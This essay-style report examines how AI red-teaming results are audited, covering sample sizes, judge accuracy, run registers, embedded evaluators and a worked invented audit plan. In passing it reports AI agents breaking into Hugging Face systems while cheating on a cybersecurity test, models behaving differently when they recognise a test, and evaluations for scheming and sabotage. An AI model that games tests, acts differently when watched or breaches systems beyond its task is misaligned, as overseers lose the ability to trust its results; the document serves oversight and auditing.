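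Kaur proposes that developers fill in a 22-entry form for each category of harm in which a test found nothing. The entries include the exact counts, the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation among related prompts and how often the same procedure finds the fault in a positive control. Kaur says developers already hold all the data the form requires, which is plausible for the counts but less so for some other entries. One of these is the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real use, including deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so developers would have to find them in their own users' traffic.

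The form also has no entry for the judge's accuracy. This matters less for a clean result if the same judge scores the positive control, because any harmful responses it misses there will lower the detection rate on the form. The adjustment works only if the judge is equally likely to recognise harmful responses from the control and from the tested model. For a success rate above zero, auditors would also need the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

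### Newer disclosures

Developers now publish a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with most major models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some of what the GPT-6.2 system cards cover, including whether AI agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI tests for these behaviours by running the same sets of tasks on successive models.

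Repeating the same tasks makes results easier to compare, but the failure rates may not carry over to real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, and found that they heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they ignored warnings. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they would fail.

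Rates can also depend on the software around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI later found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran in the set-up used for ChatGPT. Ruling out a rate 100 times lower takes about 100 times as many trials with no compromise.

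Disclosure has improved in at least one related area, the monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checked the latest system cards and research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators. All three developers had published relevant results, and OpenAI had reported a notable decline in how well people could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defined and measured some of the concepts differently, which makes the developers hard to compare. Attack success rates are hard to compare for the same reason. The paper recommends repeating the audit with access to more than the public documents.

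### New tests by outsiders

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject experts. In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests on the model.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it the final model and a version labelled "railfree", along with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk in writing. METR ran its standard suite of software tasks, which measures ability rather than resistance to attack. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post.

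METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was also narrow. Tom's Guide reports that METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess whether it behaves as intended. METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Both were partnerships with the developer, as were most of the evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. An evaluator working this way doesn't need the developer's approval to publish, but has no privileged access to unreleased models or internal records.

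Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, comparing it with other recent OpenAI models and earlier versions. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If the older models failed 1% of the time and the new one 2%, a one-sided test would need about 1,800 independent trials per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a very large comparison could miss a fault that all the models shared.

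Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 working days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

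Short deadlines are a particular problem when testing with skilled attackers, because their linked attempts count as a single trial. If one team needed a day for each independent campaign, four days without a success would rule out only success rates above 53%, while twenty days would rule out rates above 14%. More teams working in parallel could partly make up for a short deadline, if enough skilled people were available.

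### Reading the developer's records

None of these new tests measures how accurately a developer's judge scored the developer's own attacks. To measure that, outsiders have to examine stored records, as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

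An AI agent that reads logs for an auditor is also a judge, so people have to check a random sample of its verdicts too, including those on records where it found nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face incident, developers promised outsiders much deeper access. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning that Accenture's evaluators work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

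OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines what each organisation will examine, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table also includes Accenture.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
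|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, its training and test records, and monitoring records |
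| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, many stored transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of OpenAI's models, to monitor and debug training | Embedded researchers who use Goodfire's own analysis platform |
| Accenture | How Anthropic builds and deploys its models | Training and staff, with access that Anthropic compares to an employee's |

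Transluce's assignment is the closest to an audit of a developer's test results. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may use some of their own tools and tests on the available models and review many transcripts from earlier runs, so they might be able to re-score some of OpenAI's results. But the agreement covers only selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. If OpenAI also selects the transcripts, Transluce could find scoring errors in them but couldn't reliably estimate how often they occur overall.

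METR's assignment could reveal what OpenAI's monitors miss. METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within the chosen training run. In a footnote that Mother Jones cites, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Even a thorough search of one run may also produce findings that don't apply to others.

One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not lead the models to subvert their controls. The value of this claim depends on whether the same tests would catch a model that did subvert its controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to versions of a model saved during training. If one of those versions is known to misbehave, Apollo could run the tests on it as a positive control. However, OpenAI limits the work to agreed claims,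 models and periods, and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons.

Goodfire has a different role because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which would make Goodfire a second-party evaluator.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.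 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Access to staff helps evaluators check a success rate, because logs may not show everything the developer tried. An employee might know about a test the company abandoned or runs it left out of the count. If OpenAI chooses whom evaluators can interview, they are less likely to hear about such omissions.

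### What evaluators may publish

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it has access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

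Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

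This right keeps readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one, but it doesn't let them check the finding. If OpenAI removes the number of trials from a report, readers will know that something is missing but won't be able to calculate a confidence interval.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a fault that attackers could exploit. But if OpenAI fixes the fault before publication, evaluators should state which version each result describes, because a failure rate measured before the fix may be too high for the new version.

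### Payment and commercial ties

An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access if it upsets a developer. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets free use of their products. It has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies, according to NPR.

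Accenture has stronger financial ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership. When they expanded it, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report.

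A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's appointment appears to conflict with that principle. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and that it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

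Gujarat's experience with client-paid auditors is a reason to have another organisation repeat part of Accenture's work. The financial conflict doesn't show that Accenture will report dishonestly, and its evaluators may see more than OpenAI's do if Anthropic gives them the access it has described.

Other connections are harder to classify. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including tests of training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. This experience should help Apollo find weaknesses, but Apollo may now have to assess methods it helped develop. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

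### Rules on independent evaluation

Most current commitments are voluntary. In late September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

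NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations of AI developers, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them for large developers. Illinois's SB 315, however, provides for annual audits from 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because developers now have all the bargaining power.

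Requiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee an informative audit. The audit could still rely on 100 trials, an untested judge, or the same judge the developer used to train the model. Rules meant to make success rates reliable would also have to cover sample size, human checks of the judge, and reuse of the judge in training or attack search.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that mentions 20 working days, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and evaluators' conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. These disclosures can be useful even when a developer doesn't provide good conditions. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four days instead of the promised five.

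More time allows more trials, but evaluators also need to decide whether a test is good enough to support the claim based on it. Kaur considers this the distinctive role of independent evaluators, who would check whether a test had enough trials, represented real use and showed that the model could resist unfamiliar attacks. Kaur judges that METR's evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute's programme and Anthropic's own safety policy have all addressed unfamiliar attacks more directly than sample size or real use.

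## A worked audit plan with sample sizes and decision rules

This section uses an invented case. A developer is about to release a chat model and claims that its one-shot success rate is below 0.5% in each of five harm categories: fraud, cybercrime, illegal drugs, explosives and harassment. The developer reports two successes in 2,000 attempts in each category.

Two successes in 2,000 attempts would put the success rate below 0.42% at 99% confidence if the judge made no mistakes, the attempts were independent and the developer left nothing out. One more success would raise that bound to just over 0.5%, so even a single success that the judge missed or the developer omitted matters to the auditor.

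### Fixing the claim and the analysis

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The developer's claim is better but omits the model version, the goals it covers and the definition of success.

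The auditor and the developer agree that the claim covers the release version with its filters switched on. Outside experts will write several thousand goals for each category, and each goal the auditor draws gets one attempt. An attempt succeeds if the response gives specific, usable help with the goal.

They also agree on the sample sizes, the judge, the reasons for excluding an attempt and the results that would lead to each verdict. Kaur recommends registering such choices before anyone decides on deployment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A third party is better here because the developer could train the model on any goals in a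 public plan.

Without such a plan, both sides can adjust the analysis after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same problems in AI experiments that inflated false positives in research on people: stopping when the results look good, switching outcomes and reporting selectively. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls advance registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also found that changing the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent result.

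### A complete register of runs

A developer can make a model look safer by running a test several times and publishing the best result. Suppose the true attack success rate in one category is 0.6%. A test of 2,000 attempts will give a rate below 0.5% about 24% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one falls below 0.5% is 75%.

The auditor therefore asks for a register of every run, including those that crashed or the developer abandoned. Even a valid signature on the register doesn't show that every run was entered. Zhao proves, under a simple model, that if the audited party could omit a violation without changing any independent record, no sound rule can support a claim that every action complied with a policy.

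*Hearsay* (2026) tested this problem with the records of AI agents. In all 16 frameworks it examined, only the software that runs the agent wrote the record. The best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. When the researchers kept a second record outside that software, comparing the two showed what the first had left out or added. According to Zhao, a tamper-evident log written by the software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside it exposed all 28.

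In the invented case, the second record comes from the servers that run the model, and staff outside the red team maintain it. The register lists 10,000 attempts, but the servers received 11,900 requests from the red team's accounts. The developer shows that 1,500 of the missing requests crashed before the model replied. The other 400 were a completed cybercrime run that the developer dropped because it considered the prompts faulty. People read those 400 responses and find six successes, so the cybercrime result should have been eight in 2,400 instead of two in 2,000.

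*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents protect private information, used a rule that would have prevented this omission. The researchers repeated a request only if it failed before producing something to score, and never replaced a completed result because it was unsafe. They reported the final sample sizes but not the number of technical failures. An audit report should include both, because many failures could hide a pattern. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report failures and null results alongside successes.

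### Re-scoring the stored responses

The auditor draws a random sample only after the developer has frozen the register, so the developer can't remove responses it knows the auditor will read.

The auditor also chooses the scoring judge, a model that neither the developer nor the attackers have used, and doesn't tell the developer which model it is. People read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

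The blind labelling in *CoSec* is a good example to follow. Two annotators each reviewed 192 trials. They saw the relevant policy, the messages, the agent's actions and the resulting files, but not the automated verdict or the reasons for it. Chen and colleagues fixed the rules for resolving disagreements before labelling began. The published percentages imply that their automated method caught all 90 violations but wrongly flagged six of the 102 clean trials. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 118 of 2,000 harmless responses, so people still need to check its verdicts when successful attacks are rare.

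In the invented case, when the two labellers disagree, a third expert applies the written criterion without knowing who gave which label. If the criterion doesn't settle the matter, the auditor works out the audit's verdict twice, once counting the response as a success and once as a failure.

The plan also needs a level of disagreement that triggers more labelling. The auditor measures disagreement only on responses that at least one labeller considers harmful, because overall agreement looks high when successes are rare. If the labellers disagree on more than a tenth of these responses, the auditor has people read the whole category. The auditor does the same if even one success is confirmed among the unflagged responses. Both limits are judgement calls, but the second follows from how easily one more success could overturn the developer's result.

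Even a clean sample may not be enough to support the claim. For fraud, human reviewers confirm both flagged successes and find no others in a random sample of 600 of the remaining 1,998 responses. At 95% confidence, the unread responses could still include up to eight successes, which would bring the total to ten in 2,000, or 0.5%. Re-scoring also can't show whether better attacks would have worked, so the verdict depends mainly on new attacks.

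### How many fresh attacks

The auditor will give a separate verdict for each of the five categories and allows a 1% chance of error in each, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any category to at most 5%. If the auditor instead gave a single verdict that all five categories are within the limit, a 5% allowance in each would be enough. That verdict is wrong if any one category exceeds the limit, and such a category would pass at most 5% of the time. A clean result would then take 598 trials per category.

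With the 1% allowance, the required number of clean trials is

n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.995 = 919,

rounded up. But a good model can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05%, a tenth of the limit, the chance of 919 trials without a success is 0.9995^919, or 63%. If all five categories have this rate, the developer has only a 10% chance of passing in every one. Allowing a few successes makes the test fairer but requires more trials:

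| Successes allowed | Trials per category | Chance that a category with a 0.05% rate passes | Chance that all five such categories pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 919 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,325 | 86% | 46% |
| 2 | 1,678 | 95% | 76% |
| 3 | 2,006 | 98% | 91% |

The auditor in this case allows one success, which requires 6,625 trials in all. If the developer needs support in all five categories, running 2,006 trials in each would be better.

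These figures assume independent trials. Suppose the experts can think of only 92 distinct scenarios in a category and write ten versions of each, with a correlation of 0.1 between versions. A model with a 0.5% rate then has a 4% chance of a clean result on the 920 prompts, instead of 1%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 132 scenarios, or 1,320 prompts, under a beta-binomial model. The auditor avoids this problem by using each scenario only once.

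Since the verdict can depend on one response, two people read every response to the fresh attacks. At a minute each, that takes about 220 hours. The readers may still miss some harmful responses, and if they catch only 80%, the audit needs 1,657 trials instead of 1,325. The auditor can again check their detection rate with known harmful responses. If they catch at least 90 out of 100, the auditor can rule out a rate below 80% at 99% confidence. This check has its own chance of error, which a strict plan would subtract from the 1% allowed for the category. For simplicity, the rest of the example assumes that the readers miss nothing.

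As a positive control, the auditor also tests an earlier version of the model, on which this kind of attack succeeded about 5% of the time. The auditor makes 200 attempts on it in each category and mixes them with the others, so that neither the attackers nor the readers know which model produced a response. About ten attempts per category should succeed. If the attacks and the judging work properly, there is less than a 1% chance of three successes or fewer, so the auditor won't accept a low count on the new model in any category with so few successes on the earlier one.

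### What audit sampling contributes

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem when they check whether a company follows its own procedures. The PCAOB has told them to base sample size on the error rate they could tolerate (0.5% in the invented case), the error rate they expect (0.05%) and the risk they accept of trusting the procedures too much (1%). The expected rate determines how many successes the plan should allow, though it is easy to overlook.

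The plan that allows no successes is a form of discovery sampling, which auditors use when they expect errors to be very rare and want to know whether there are any (AccountingTools, *Discovery sampling definition*). An audit guide from the US housing department, HUD (2011), gives a sample of 48 for 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, if the auditor finds no errors. The clean-result formula gives 45 for the same targets. The same principle applies to red teaming, but the plan here needs a larger sample because its tolerable rate is ten times lower and its confidence level is higher.

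ISO (2022) sets out two-stage plans, in which the auditor draws a second sample if the first is inconclusive. Such a plan could start here with 1,000 attempts per category. If none succeeded, the results would support the claim. If one succeeded, the auditor would make another 460 attempts, all of which would have to fail. The chance of wrongly supporting the claim stays at 1%, and a category with a 0.05% success rate passes 85% of the time. Such a category needs about 1,140 attempts on average, compared with 1,325 in the fixed plan.

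### Looking at the results as they arrive

An auditor who extends a test without having planned to increases the chance of wrongly supporting the claim. Suppose the auditor plans 919 attempts with no success allowed, gets one success and continues to 1,325 attempts under the rule that allows one. The chance of this error rises from 1% to 1.6%, and it reaches 2% if the auditor is also willing to continue to 1,678 attempts and allow two. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find.

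They use tests that remain valid however often the auditor looks. One of these, a sequential likelihood ratio, works like a series of bets. In this case, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets that the true rate is 0.05%, not 0.5%. After each attempt the score is multiplied by

- 0.9995 / 0.995, or about 1.0045, if the attack fails
- 0.0005 / 0.005, or 0.1, if it succeeds.

If the true rate is 0.5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The auditor can therefore support the claim as soon as the score reaches 100. This takes 1,021 attempts if none succeed, about 100 more than the fixed plan, and each success adds about 510 attempts. If a category's true rate is 0.05%, its score reaches 100 after about 1,370 attempts on average.

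A second score can test whether the rate is too high. If the auditor bets on 2% against 0.5%, each success multiplies this score by 4 and each failure by about 0.985. Eight successes in the first 400 attempts would take it past 100 and contradict the claim. The plan should also set a maximum number of attempts. If neither score has reached 100 by then, the result is inconclusive.

Each category has its own pair of scores, and a threshold of 100 keeps the 1% allowance. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) also discusses ways to merge sequential tests from several data streams into one valid test. This could help an auditor who only wants to know whether any category exceeds the limit.

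Checking results early is different from using them to choose the next goal. Zhou and colleagues allow auditors to do both when testing whether a model does badly on some sizeable group of inputs. They sometimes reached a conclusion after about 20 observations, but they were looking for groups with failure rates far above 0.5%. They also stress that a sample aimed at difficult cases can't be used to estimate average performance. In the invented case, the auditor can check the results at any time under a sequential plan, but must keep drawing goals at random and run any targeted search for weaknesses as a separate test.

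Passing an audit may mean little if the auditor's search strategy is weak. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a serious fault. Each result was statistically correct for that particular audit, but it didn't show that the system was robust.

### Three verdicts

Zhao proposes three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor who finds a claim undecidable must name the record that would have settled it. These rules are for claims that every action complied with a policy, so a single violation contradicts the claim. A claim about a rate needs numerical limits instead.

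With 1,325 trials, the auditor supports the claim if there is at most one success and contradicts it if there are at least 14. If the true rate were 0.5% or lower, 14 or more successes would occur less than 1% of the time. Anything from two to 13 is "not determined". These are the results of the fresh attacks in the invented case:

| Category | Successes in 1,325 attempts | Successes in 200 attempts on the positive control | Verdict |
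|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 11 | Supported |
| Cybercrime | 17 | 9 | Contradicted |
| Illegal drugs | 5 | 12 | Not determined |
| Explosives | 1, plus 1 disputed | 10 | Not determined |
| Harassment | 0 | 2 | Not determined |

For drugs, the observed rate of 0.38% is below the limit, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, and only a larger sample can settle whether it is below the limit too. For explosives, the verdict depends on a response the experts disagreed on, so the auditor should publish both possible verdicts and say which part of the criterion was unclear. For harassment, the attacks hardly worked even on a model known to be vulnerable, so the clean result is weak evidence that the new model is safe. The auditor needs more effective attacks rather than just a larger number of them.

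Models close to the limit will often receive a verdict of "not determined." Even a category with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, has only about a 45% chance of producing 14 successes. A developer could take advantage of this by describing the verdict as a failure to find a problem, so the report should give the range of plausible rates next to each verdict.

The report also lists the 400 omitted cybercrime attempts. They would belong in it even if the fresh attacks had supported the claim, because the omission affects how far readers can trust the developer's other figures. Zhao similarly recommends reporting a lost log separately from the verdict.

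All five verdicts apply only to the version tested. Brundage and colleagues describe certifications that are valid only while their assumptions hold and that auditors review or downgrade after a material change. A new filter or another round of training would be a material change here.

### With only logs or only public access

An auditor who has the developer's logs but no access to the model can't run fresh attacks or the positive control. With an independent record of the runs, the auditor can still find omitted attempts, re-score the responses and correct the reported rate. These checks could contradict the developer's figure, but they could support it only for the attacks the developer tried. Without that record, the auditor can't establish that the developer reported all its runs.

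Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked under similar limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

With only public access, the auditor can't use the register, draw the random sample of stored responses or do the re-scoring. The auditor can still run the fresh attacks if the developer doesn't block the accounts, and 1,325 attempts per category can support or contradict a claim about the product as sold. The auditor would need a positive control from elsewhere, such as an open model with a known weakness. This can show that the attacks and the judging work in general, but the open model may be much easier to break than the developer's.

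The auditor also can't be sure which version of the model is answering. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the model and the tests inside protected hardware, which produces a cryptographic record of the results. Users could then check that they are using the audited model. The researchers built a prototype for Llama 3.1. The method requires the developer's cooperation.

More queries can sometimes make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings when estimating how differently a model treats two groups. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. Both experiments used small classifiers,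 so they are only a rough guide to red teaming. They do suggest that an outsider can measure a rate with enough queries but will find it harder to catch a developer who treats the auditor's queries differently.
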